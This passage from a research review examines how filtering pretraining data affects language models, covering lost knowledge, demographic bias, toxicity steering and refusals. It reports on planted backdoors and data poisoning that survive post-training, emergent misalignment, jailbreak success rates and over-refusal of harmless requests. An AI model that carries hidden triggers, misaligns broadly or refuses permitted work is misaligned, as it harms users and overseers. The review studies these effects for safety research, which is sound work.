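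Even in fine-tuning, emergent misalignment doesn't appear in every model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, though larger models were more susceptible. It usually appeared after the model had learned the narrow task, so stopping training earlier often prevented it. Vetter and colleagues, however, found it in all four of their models, perhaps because they chose different models or training data.

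Pretraining data could instead affect how far bad behavior spreads after a model is fine-tuned on bad examples. Askin and colleagues tested this with a small model and an artificial language in which every task had two valid answers, one arbitrarily labeled misaligned. They varied the share of misaligned answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%, trained the model to give the other answer, and then fine-tuned it to give the misaligned one on a single task and subject. For a hard task, the rate of misaligned answers elsewhere rose from about 7% to 15% as the pretraining share increased. For an easy task, it stayed between 15% and 18%. These pretraining shares are far larger than any plausible share of missed documents, and the answers had no harmful meaning.

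Tice and colleagues found that cleaner pretraining data gave no such protection in natural language. They fine-tuned their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. All the models became broadly misaligned, including the one pretrained on filtered data and the one that had trained on text about well-behaved AI. A pretraining filter with near-perfect recall would therefore not prevent emergent misalignment if bad examples got into later training.

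Subliminal learning also depends on how closely the teacher and student models are related. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned small base models on number lists from a teacher with a favorite animal. When student and teacher started as the same model, 97% of the students favored the animal more than any student trained on ordinary number lists did. Among these, the median rise in the probability of naming the animal was 35 percentage points. When the two models had started pretraining from different random parameters and seen the data in a different order, only 19% of students did, with a median rise of 0.8 percentage points.

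Some researchers doubt that the effect is general. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. Tang and colleagues disagree because they also found the effect when they trained all of a model's parameters. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the effect in Qwen and Gemma models but reports almost no effect in Ministral models.

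Most web pages come from people or from unrelated models, and a new model starts pretraining from random parameters. Subliminal learning from missed web pages should therefore be weak. The risk is greater when a developer trains an existing model further on text generated by a close relative, which can happen in midtraining as well as post-training. A harm score for each document would offer little protection in that case, so the developer would also need to know which model wrote the text and test how that model behaves.

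## What does a model lose when harmless documents are removed?

Wrongly removing harmless documents can hurt a model in three ways. The model has less text to learn from, it learns less about subjects close to the filter's target, and its training data covers some groups of people less than others. Harm filters currently cause a small loss of text. Experiments have found larger losses in knowledge of nearby subjects. The effect on groups of people is the least certain, because recent audits counted what filters remove without training models on the rest.

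### Less text overall

Developers usually replace removed documents with other text, so a developer with plenty of unused text loses almost nothing in volume. One who has run out must repeat text that the model has already seen.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested an extreme version of this. They passed a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl through five standard quality filters, none of which looks for harm.

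| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two very common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Pages without much repeated text | 45.3% |
| English | Pages that a classifier recognizes as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all of the above and some similar tests | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that are not duplicates and that a quality classifier rates highly | 2.1% |

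They trained models of different sizes on each version and on the unfiltered sample until more training stopped helping or they reached the limit of their computing power. They then measured the models' loss on three collections of fairly clean text. In the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, the unfiltered sample seemed unlikely ever to match the four looser filters, however long the training. In models with 330 million parameters or more, it led to lower loss than all five filters after enough training, and did so earlier in larger models.

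DCLM-Baseline left only about 14 million tokens, which might have been too few for a fair test. Mohri and colleagues therefore tested it with 100 million tokens, and the unfiltered sample still gave better results.

### Why the cost grows with compute

A developer with little computing power can't train on all the available text, so a quality filter picks the better part of it. With more computing power, the filtered text runs out and the model starts repeating it. After 11 billion training tokens, a model has gone through the unfiltered sample about 16 times but through the RefinedWeb version about 126 times. The model learns less from each further pass, while the removed pages would have contained something new.

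Larger models also have more room for poor text. Mohri and colleagues show this with a simple linear model that has to learn ρ independent patterns, some from good text and some from bad, but has room for only *r* of them. Its smallest possible extra error is

σ²₍*r*+1₎ + σ²₍*r*+2₎ + … + σ²₍ρ₎

where each σ measures how much a pattern contributes, from the largest to the smallest. If *r* is smaller than ρ, the patterns compete for space and some go unlearned. Once *r* reaches ρ, the extra error is zero, and the bad text no longer crowds out the good.

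Very bad text did not harm real models in one experiment. A model with 330 million parameters was trained on real text plus twice as much shuffled text, made from web pages outside the sample by putting the words of each page in random order. It reached a lower loss than it did on the real text alone. Shuffled pages still show which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris".

A larger filtered corpus takes longer to exhaust, so unfiltered text overtakes it only after more training. The table shows when unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb in a model with 1 billion parameters. The last column is calculated from the first two.

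| Unfiltered sample | Passes needed | Training tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | about 1 | about 0.7 billion |
| 2 billion tokens | about 3 | about 6 billion |
| 10 billion tokens | about 10 | about 100 billion |

A model with only 80 million parameters, trained on the 10-billion-token sample, never reached a crossing point. Mohri and colleagues extend these trends to a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl and estimate that training on all of it would beat RefinedWeb at about 10^30 operations. That is 2,000 times the compute of the largest training run they cite, and far beyond the range they tested.

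These results are a poor guide to how much a model loses from harm filtering today, because even the mildest of the five filters removed about half of the tokens, while the harm filters in the experiments described so far removed about 5% to 20%. If a filter removes 8.4% of the text, a developer can fill the gap by repeating about 9% of the rest once. Earlier work that the researchers cite found that repeated text keeps most of its value for about four passes.

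The results suggest that developers with more computing power should worry more about removing harmless documents, because they will have less unused text to replace them with. The results don't show that harm filters are unnecessary, because loss on clean text doesn't measure whether a model has learned to deceive people or knows how to make a weapon.

### Gaps beside the target

False positives are concentrated in subjects close to the filter's target, because the scorer identifies the target by words and topics that those subjects share. Lowering the threshold removes harmless documents in these subjects first. A filter for medicine removes a lot of biology. A filter for attack tools would probably remove security engineering, because a guide to fixing a software flaw has to describe the flaw and may include code that exploits it.

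An overall false positive rate can conceal a large loss in one subject. The filter in the 500-million-document example wrongly removes 2% of harmless documents, or 10 million. Suppose that 5 million harmless documents are about a neighboring subject and the filter removes 60% of them, or 3 million. The other 7 million removed are only 1.4% of the harmless documents in all other subjects.

What remains may also be worse than what the filter took out. In another simplified model, Mohri and colleagues assume that a language model answers a question by weighing up the training documents most similar to it. Say that a share *p* of those documents supports the right answer, and the filter keeps a share *k* of them and a share *w* of the documents supporting a wrong one. The share of support for the right answer then becomes

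*pk* / (*pk* + (1 − *p*)*w*)

Filtering helps with that question only if *k* is larger than *w*. In subjects near a harm filter's target, *k* may be smaller. For example, suppose 90% of the pages similar to a question about how a virus spreads support the right answer. Many of these pages are technical, so a word list might keep only 40% of them. It might keep 90% of the pages with a wrong answer, because most are casual posts without technical terms. Support for the right answer would then fall from 90% to 80%.

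Shilov and colleagues measured such a loss in their experiments on Wikipedia. One filter removed only the biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the tokens, and a stricter one also removed the neighboring subjects. Each figure below shows how much less computing power an unfiltered model would have needed to match the filtered one on articles of that kind. A negative figure means the filtered model did better.

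| Test articles | Biology removed | Biology and neighboring subjects removed |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% |
| Culture, geography, history | −10% | −15% |

Removing the neighboring subjects barely reduced the model's knowledge of biology further, but it cut the model's effective compute in those subjects by two-thirds. A developer who accepts many wrong removals to catch the last few misses could similarly lose much useful knowledge while removing little more of the harmful kind. However, the stricter filter removed three whole subject areas, and most harm filters remove less from neighboring subjects.

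The 7% loss has a different cause. The first filter kept articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, but the model still got worse at predicting them because the removed biology articles also contain some medicine and chemistry. Even a filter that made no errors would therefore weaken the model somewhat in subjects related to the one it removes.

Glarou and Jaggi tested a more typical filter, their low-threshold one for medicine. They measured how low a probability each model assigned to the correct answers to exam questions, compared with a model of the same size trained on unfiltered text, so higher numbers are worse.

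| Parameters | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | +1.39 | +0.49 | +0.03 |
| 224 million | +1.24 | +0.30 | −0.10 |
| 521 million | +1.37 | +0.40 | +0.01 |
| 1.03 billion | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |

These figures are differences in loss per token, on a logarithmic scale. For the largest model, +0.44 means the typical probability of each token in a correct biology answer fell by about 36%. The +0.03 in other subjects means a drop of about 3%. The increase in loss for biology was between a quarter and a third of the increase for medicine, and it did not shrink steadily as the models grew.

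In the smallest model, filtering raised the loss on medical papers, as intended, but it raised the loss on abstracts from the biology archive bioRxiv about 1.3 times as much. The two archives differ in style and the abstracts are short, so the ratio may not reflect lost knowledge alone.

Some of the damage to biology must come from correct removals, as it did in the Wikipedia experiment. Wrong removals probably contributed too, since more than half of the removed documents were not medical. Glarou and Jaggi did not separate the two effects, which would have required training another model on a corpus with only the medical documents removed.

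More precise filtering can reduce the damage, as Rathi and Radford found when they removed tokens instead of documents. But when Glarou and Jaggi tested models on exams, their token filter had removed more medical knowledge than their document filter and increased the loss in biology by almost the same proportion. When two subjects overlap this much, more precise filtering may not preserve much of the neighboring one.

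### Which people and topics do filters remove?

Researchers noticed in 2021 that harm filters remove some groups' text more than others'. Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined C4, whose makers had removed pages containing words from a list of mostly sexual terms. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) report in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* that Dodge's team found such lists also suppress harmless writing by gay and transgender people and by sex educators. Albert Xu and colleagues showed the same year as Dodge's study that such filtering can make a model work less well for the affected community. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, by Johannes Welbl and colleagues, also from 2021, is often cited on the high false positive rates of simple filters and their failure to catch harm that depends on context.

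*What Are They Filtering Out?* compares seven filters on the same text. Marco Stranisci and Christian Hardmeier took five samples of about 100,000 English documents each from Common Crawl. They found people's names in the documents and looked up each person's gender and origin in a database built from Wikidata. An average sample contained about 128,000 mentions of people, of which 21% referred to women. The table shows the share of each group's mentions that each filter would remove. "Post-colonial" is the researchers' term, which also covers minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

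| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list (sexual terms) | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list (slurs) | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API (toxicity) | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier (hate speech) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check classifier (toxicity) | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
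| Quality, compared with Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality, compared with OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Each of the five harm filters removed mentions of women at the highest rate. The gap was negligible for Perspective API, at about five mentions per sample. It was large for profanity-check, which removed mentions of Western women four times as often as mentions of Western men. The two quality filters instead removed mentions of men more often.

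The harm filters removed so little that women's share of all mentions hardly changed. Based on the table, the Shutterstock list, which had the largest effect of the five, would lower that share from 21.5% to 21.2%. The stricter quality filter would raise it to 24.7%, but would also remove a third of the mentions of women. A developer concerned only with this share would therefore have little reason to worry about harm filters.

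The losses are more serious in some topics. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, though it was not among the five most common before filtering. A developer may want some of these removals, but others look like mistakes. For example, "married to" was among the five most frequent matches for the Hatebase list. The study had no human labels to show how many removals were wrong. It also applied the harm filters to single sentences, so a filter that removes a whole page because of one word would remove more harmless text.

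The topics that disappear also depend on the filter. Only 36% of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged were also flagged by profanity-check, so a developer who switched from one to the other would lose largely different text.

In 2026, Stranisci and colleagues audited four pretraining filters across more kinds of identity. They ran the filters over sentences from about 103,000 Common Crawl documents and kept the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged. Among these, the Shutterstock list had flagged 77% of the sentences mentioning transgender people, compared with 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. It had flagged 61% of those mentioning women and 47% of those mentioning men. The other three filters showed no comparable gap against women or transgender people. The Hatebase list flagged sentences about transgender people less often than those about cisgender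 people (3.5% against 5.7%).

These percentages leave out every sentence that no filter flagged, so they don't show how often a filter flags sentences about each group. Suppose a word list flags 30 out of 1,000 sentences about each of two groups. If other filters flag 30 different sentences about the first group but only 10 about the second, the word list accounts for 50% of the flagged sentences about the first group and 75% of those about the second, even though it flagged both at the same rate. The audit shows that mentions of transgender people, when flagged, were usually flagged for sexual vocabulary, but it does not show how much more often filters remove such mentions from a corpus.

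Two linguistics students also judged 500 of the sentences. They weighed the harm of keeping each one against the harm of removing it, and would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. The sample was chosen to include many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so this figure does not estimate the filters' precision on a corpus. The students' agreement, corrected for chance, was only moderate.

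The students' reasons for keeping sentences show what a model might lose. They most often kept a sentence because it contained practical information, as 76 did. One of these, which a toxicity classifier had flagged, explained how a wart is examined by scraping off a little skin. They kept another 54 sentences because they expressed a political view, and 16 because they were first-person accounts. The students also judged similar texts differently. They marked some advertisements for sex work for removal because the ads treated women as objects, and marked others for keeping because sex workers might otherwise go unrepresented.

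Neither audit involved training a model. A model might still learn how doctors examine warts from thousands of other pages, so losing one page might not matter. The loss is more likely to matter when a filter removes most of a corpus's text about a small group or a rare condition.

### Why benchmark averages hardly move

Filtered models often do no worse than unfiltered ones on general benchmarks, as O'Brien and colleagues found. This is good evidence that most of what a model knows survives filtering, and for many uses that is what matters. But general benchmarks contain few questions about subjects close to the one being filtered, so they can miss what a model loses there when harmless documents are removed.

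A narrow gap in a model's knowledge has little effect on its average score. Glarou and Jaggi tested biology and other subjects with MMLU, a common benchmark. Apart from health and medicine, it has 12,271 questions, of which 454, or 3.7%, are about biology. If a filtered model gets 10 percentage points worse at biology and stays the same elsewhere, its average falls by 0.37 points. For a model that answers about half the questions correctly, the margin of error on the average is about 0.9 points either way, so that drop would be too small to distinguish from chance. On the biology questions alone, the margin is about 4.6 points, so a 10-point drop would probably stand out.

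Improvements in other subjects can hide the gap completely. When a developer replaces the removed documents, the model trains on more text about everything else, which is why the filtered models in the Wikipedia experiment got better at culture, geography and history. In the biology example, a gain of 0.4 points on the other questions would leave the average unchanged.

The same can happen when researchers average the loss over a text. In the experiment by Mohri and colleagues, the model trained with twice as much shuffled text as real text did better on average over whole documents. That advantage disappeared on the first word or part of a word, where the model could not yet tell whether the document was shuffled. This exception hardly matters in practice, but the average does not show it.

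Many small models score close to random guessing on multiple-choice questions, so their accuracy can't fall much, no matter how much they have lost. Glarou and Jaggi therefore measured the probability the models assigned to the correct answers instead of counting how many they got right.

A subject score can in turn hide a gap in the model's knowledge of one topic. If 10 of the 454 biology questions were about how viruses enter cells, a model that went from answering all 10 correctly to answering none would lose 2.2 points on biology and less than 0.1 on the whole benchmark. If the benchmark has no questions on a topic, as is probably true of wart examinations, its score can't show that the model has lost that topic.

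## Does filtering make a model worse at handling harmful topics?

Filtering out toxic language can make a model worse at handling it. Models that see little toxic language in pretraining recognize it less well, and some experiments suggest that developers then find it harder to train or steer them away from it. Filtering out a body of knowledge, such as medicine or virology, seems to do little harm as long as the model only has to refuse the whole subject.

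A filter can make a model worse at handling harmful topics even if it makes no errors. Suppose a filter removes every abusive page in a corpus and nothing else, and a user asks a model trained on the remaining pages whether a colleague's message is insulting. The filter has removed most of the examples from which the model could have learned to recognize an insult. A better scorer would have prevented some of the losses in the previous section by keeping more harmless documents, but it makes this problem worse because it catches more abusive pages. Scorer errors can make the problem worse too, when the filter also removes pages that report on or criticize abuse.

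### Adding toxic text on purpose

Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) that filtering toxic text out of pretraining data made models worse at identifying toxicity and at answering questions in most of the subjects tested. Developers therefore seemed to face a choice between a base model that writes toxic text and one that recognizes it poorly.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether this still holds after post-training. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, on 20 billion tokens of C4, a cleaned-up web corpus. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in shares from 0% to 25%. They trained two models for each share.

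The more 4chan text a model was trained on, the better it identified toxic statements in ToxiGen, a test set about minority groups. Accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, stayed between 31.2% and 32.8%.

Li and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether the text it has just processed is toxic. They trained one on each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that relate words to each other. On average, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained on 25% 4chan text than in the one trained on none. But the model trained on 4chan text had more heads with very accurate probes, which matters for methods that change only those heads.

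Their explanation is that a model represents each concept as a direction in its internal activity and has more concepts than dimensions to put them in. Some directions must therefore overlap. Li and colleagues measure the entanglement of a concept *i* by its largest overlap with any other concept:

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, over all *j* other than *i*

Each *v* is a direction of length 1, so *E* ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same line). If toxicity and, say, informal speech overlap by 0.9, pushing a model 10 units away from toxicity also pushes it 9 units away from informal speech.

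Li and colleagues trained a tiny model with 12 patterns to learn and only 4 dimensions. The average entanglement between patterns could not fall below 0.43, and was about 0.8 in practice. Patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest, but became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of them. By analogy, a model trained on filtered text would have no direction for toxicity that is separate from its other concepts.

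### Steering the models away from toxicity

The main test used activation steering, which shifts a model's internal activity while it is writing. Li and colleagues chose the 30 heads with the best probes and shifted them away from toxicity at three strengths. The models then continued 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings meant to draw toxic continuations. An automatic scorer rated the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100. Loss on ordinary web text measured how much the steering damaged the model in general.

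| Steering | ToxiGen, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained without it. With even weak steering, it was less toxic. The benefit peaked when 4chan text made up 10% of the training data. Larger shares made the steered models more toxic again, though still less toxic than the model trained without 4chan text.

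The table overstates the 4chan model's advantage at the higher steering strengths, because the same setting damaged that model more. Comparing the two models at a similar loss is fairer. The 4chan model had a loss of 2.85 with medium steering, and the other model had 2.88 with strong steering. At those settings, the 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen (8 against 20) but about equally toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14 against 13). With weak steering, it was less toxic on both tests.

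The extra damage is also hard to reconcile with the explanation. If toxicity were less entangled with the 4chan model's other abilities, steering should have harmed those abilities less. The same steering setting may have shifted this model's activations further.

The pattern was similar after ordinary post-training. The next table shows the models' toxicity after Li and colleagues trained them on either example conversations or pairs of better and worse answers.

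| 4chan share | Conversations, ToxiGen | Conversations, RealToxicityPrompts | Answer pairs, ToxiGen | Answer pairs, RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 28.0 | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 26.2 | 33.9 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 25.8 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 25.8 | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 26.4 | 29.3 | 16.0 |

Toxic pretraining text helped a lot with answer pairs and very little with conversations. It also seemed to help against an attack that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Under strong steering, the attack succeeded on 38.5% of 200 requests against the model pretrained with 10% 4chan text, compared with 46% against the model pretrained with none. With so few requests, that difference could be due to chance.

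Li and colleagues added an extreme kind of text to an already cleaned corpus. They did not test a filter, though they present their result as a definitive answer to whether developers should filter toxic text. Mendu and colleagues labeled about 4% of pages in raw web text and 2% in C4 as toxic, so a real filter deals with a smaller share of toxic text than the smallest share Li and colleagues added.

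Assume that the effect is proportional to the toxic share of the data between 0% and 5%, and that toxic web pages have the same effect as 4chan posts. A filter that cut the toxic share from 4% to 1% would then leave the finished model roughly 3 to 6 points more toxic after training on answer pairs, and 0.5 to 1 point more toxic after training on conversations. This is a real drawback but not a large one, and most toxic web pages are probably milder than 4chan.

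### Refusing a subject the model never learned

Knowledge filters raise a similar worry. A model that knows nothing about a dangerous subject might not recognize questions about it or learn to refuse them. Rathi and Radford tested this with medicine. They fine-tuned their largest models, using three random seeds, to refuse health questions in a single sentence and answer general requests normally. Then they tested the models on new questions of both kinds.

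The results depended on how they had filtered the pretraining data:

- The model trained with a placeholder in place of each medical token refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and showed no notable increase in refusals of general requests.
- Another model could read the medical tokens but did not train on predicting them. It refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model.
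- The model trained without medical documents did badly. It refused general requests almost as often as health questions.

The most thorough filter made refusal training easier, which seems to contradict the findings on toxicity. Rathi and Radford attribute the difference to what each model has to tell apart. A model that has never seen the word "catheter" can learn to refuse whenever it meets unfamiliar words. This doesn't work for toxic text, which mostly consists of words the model knows from other pages. The same words can also be toxic or harmless depending on the speaker, as when "I know where you live" comes from a stranger making a threat or a friend offering a lift.

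The model that could read medical tokens fits this account. It had seen the words in context, so they were not completely unfamiliar, and it did not become better at refusing.

The document-filtered model's failure is harder to explain, but the model probably had trouble learning when to write a refusal rather than recognizing medical questions. Rathi and Radford trained probes to separate medical tokens from others, and these did almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones, with the gap narrowing as the models grew. The document-filtered model also seldom refused general requests when they trained it to give a special refusal token instead of a sentence.

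However, unfamiliarity is a crude signal. When Rathi and Radford trained probes to distinguish neurology papers from infectious disease papers, the probes did much worse in token-filtered models than in unfiltered or document-filtered ones. They tested this only in models with 61 million parameters, and larger models might do better. But the result makes sense, because if all medical words are equally unfamiliar to a model, it has little basis for telling one branch of medicine from another.

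A developer may therefore be able to teach a token-filtered model to refuse all medical questions, but not to refuse questions about infectious disease while still answering questions about neurology. The refusal experiment did not test distinctions this fine, because its harmless requests were general instructions, which are much easier to tell from health questions than biology questions would be.

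### Removing harmful text or rewriting it

Maini and colleagues compared filtering with alternatives that keep harmful topics in the corpus. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of their data and gave them the same post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the models on grade-school math problems, because even such harmless training can weaken refusals. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests afterwards. The first row is for filtered data, and each later row adds something to the one above.

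| Pretraining data | Complied with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten versions of documents scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals based on documents scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| Plus texts that explain why such content is wrong | 23.0% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. Before the math training, the unfiltered model complied with only 1.6% of requests, and the model in the last row of the table complied with 0.7%. The figures in the table therefore measure how well the models kept refusing after further training more than how well they learned to refuse in the first place.

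The experiment also can't separate the effect of losing harmful documents from the effect of losing harmless ones. Keeping only documents with a score of 0 is a very strict filter. The same team's small classifier gave a 0 to only 77% of documents in the corpus of Minder and colleagues, so a similar filter would remove nearly a quarter of that corpus. Many of the removed documents would be harmless pages on sensitive subjects, and a model might need those pages to learn how people discuss such subjects responsibly.

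Rewriting keeps the subject but changes how the text treats it. One original page offered a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with little more than a caption and an invitation to comment. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains lynching and racism. Filtering alone had raised compliance, and adding rewritten texts like this one then lowered it by twice as much, 10 points. Part of this improvement may come from more well-written text about ethics rather than from restoring the topics the filter had removed.

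Rewriting may also create a weakness. In an early report, Minder and colleagues found that Maini and colleagues' finished model was easier to manipulate with harmful requests phrased as educational ones. They suspect that the rewritten texts taught the model to treat an educational framing as a sign that a harmful subject is acceptable.

Rewriting is also unsuitable for some harmful content. It is meant to preserve the facts in a page, so a model trained on a rewritten protocol for growing a dangerous virus would still learn the protocol.

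### A filter that made little difference

Minder and colleagues used a milder filter than Maini and colleagues, with a threshold of 3, and found no clear effect on how well the model handled harmful topics. They compared the filtered model with an unfiltered one and with three models trained on the comments they had added. All five models had the same post-training.

Minder and colleagues tested the models with eight sets of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The average success rate ranged from 13.9% to 19.4% across the models with 1.7 billion parameters, so filtering changed it by at most 5.5 points. In the earlier report, which used fewer tests, the filtered model was as safe as the unfiltered one or slightly less safe. When a reader asked whether the difference was noise, Minder and colleagues replied that they could say only that filtering had brought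 no significant benefit.

Filtering did not seem to change the models' values much either. Minder and colleagues used moral dilemmas to rank the values of filtered and unfiltered models with 3 billion parameters, then compared each ranking with the written principles they wanted the assistant to follow. Both kinds of model agreed with the principles on 28% to 32% of pairs of values, below the 50% expected by chance. Both ranked learning and creativity highest and privacy and freedom lowest.

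They also checked for over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests because they sound harmful. A model with a poor grasp of harmful topics could refuse an innocent question about how to kill a computer process, as well as comply with a disguised harmful request. All five models refused at similar rates on 1,176 harmless requests that sound harmful.

Over-refusal seems to depend more on post-training. Maini and colleagues' finished model refused 33.2% of these harmless requests. When Minder and colleagues post-trained its base model themselves, the rate fell to 17.3%, but jailbreaks succeeded more often. Maini and colleagues had found no increase in over-refusal on their own test of 300 requests, so the choice of requests probably matters too.

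All this is weak evidence about how much removing harmful text hurts a model, because the audit of the filter's scorer showed that most of the flagged documents were probably harmless. A filter that removes little harmful text can't do much to improve or worsen a model's understanding of harm.

A better indication comes from another experiment by Minder and colleagues, who trained a model on the comments but not on the harmful documents they referred to, which the model could still read as context. This model resisted jailbreaks less well than one trained on both, and followed the written principles little better than one trained without comments. They made this comparison only at the smaller model size, but it suggests that comments on harmful text work better when the model also learns to predict the text itself.

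### Which targets carry this cost?

Filtering out toxic language probably makes a model somewhat worse at handling it. Longpre and colleagues found this effect in recognizing toxic text, Li and colleagues in steering and post-training, and Maini and colleagues in refusals, but these results don't show how much a typical harm filter affects a large modern model. The effect should matter most for models that have to judge toxic text, such as forum moderators.

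Filtering out hazardous knowledge has a smaller downside than filtering out toxic text, partly because a failed refusal does less harm. A model trained without toxic pages can still write a threatening letter from ordinary words if it fails to recognize the request, whereas a model trained without virology has little correct information to give if it fails to refuse a question about growing a virus. Its answer could still mislead someone with an innocent question, as when the token-filtered model attributed botulism to bullying. So even a model without dangerous knowledge benefits from being trained to respond that it can't help.

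The evidence is less clear for text about misbehaving AI. Tice and colleagues found that a model trained on extra text of this kind behaved better after post-training than the unfiltered model, a result similar to the one with 4chan. But the filtered model also did better than the unfiltered one, so there is no sign that filtering made post-training less effective. Their test did not measure whether a model could recognize deception by another AI system, an ability developers might want in a model that monitors other models.

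A knowledge filter does more damage when the model must separate dangerous questions from harmless ones on nearly the same subject. A nurse who asks how a vaccine weakens a virus uses many of the same words as someone trying to make the virus more dangerous. If the filter has removed pages on both topics, the model may know too little to tell the two questions apart, and it may learn to refuse the nurse as well.

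## Which error can later training repair more easily?

Later training can usually repair the loss of harmless documents more easily than the effects of harmful documents the filter missed. The developer still has the removed documents and can add them to later training, whereas training meant to erase dangerous knowledge mostly hides it. Post-training corrects bad habits most reliably when it targets them, and a developer can only target habits they know about.

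Later training can repair some kinds of damage from each error but not others. A developer who prefers a high threshold can argue that misses are easy to repair, because post-training teaches a model to behave well whatever it read before. One who prefers a low threshold can argue the same about wrong removals, because the missing text can be added back later.

### Post-training corrects what it targets

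The first argument has some support. Most of the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted disappeared after fine-tuning on clean conversations, and post-training lowered the share of misaligned choices made by Tice and colleagues' unfiltered model from 45% to 34%. Correction can also take little data when the developer knows what to correct. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI chat model, by fine-tuning it on 10,000 examples, of which 90 or 180 contained the trigger. Further fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples of good behavior greatly weakened the backdoor but did not eliminate it.

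Post-training is less effective against behavior it doesn't address. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then post-trained the models to be helpful and safe.

| Planted behavior | Needs a trigger? | Measurable after post-training? |
|---|---|---|
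| Writing gibberish | Yes | Yes |
| Repeating the text of the prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No |
| Favoring a product or a false fact | No | Yes |

When given the trigger, some post-trained models answered every prompt with gibberish. This behavior survived post-training even when planted text made up only 0.001% of tokens, a fifth of the missed share in the 500-million-document example.

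The only behavior that didn't survive was the one that safety training directly opposes. That fits the idea that post-training repairs what it targets, but the models may never have learned this behavior properly. Zhang and colleagues measured success rates only after post-training, and the trigger often made the models incoherent. Evan Hubinger and colleagues had earlier found that safety training failed to remove backdoors, but they had planted those backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data.

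General tendencies can persist too. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tested models for cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment. When the researchers swapped the fine-tuning data between pretrained models, each model mostly kept the biases from its own pretraining. Ordinary fine-tuning data doesn't target these biases, and it wouldn't target an unnoticed attitude that a model had picked up from documents the filter missed.

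### Does a corrected model slip back?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that post-training is easy to undo because it uses so little data. In their theory, further training on something else worsens a model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches more. Up to a constant factor,

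damage to post-training / damage to pretraining ≈ pretraining data / post-training data

Tice and colleagues used about 550 billion tokens before post-training and 4 billion in the conversation part of post-training, so the ratio for their models would be about 140. The proof assumes that texts in the data follow a particular distribution, and Ji and colleagues say this assumption still needs testing.

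Ji and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers were safer before the unsafe training but less safe after it. Safety fell quickly at first and then leveled off, which the researchers interpret as a return to the model's pretrained behavior. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

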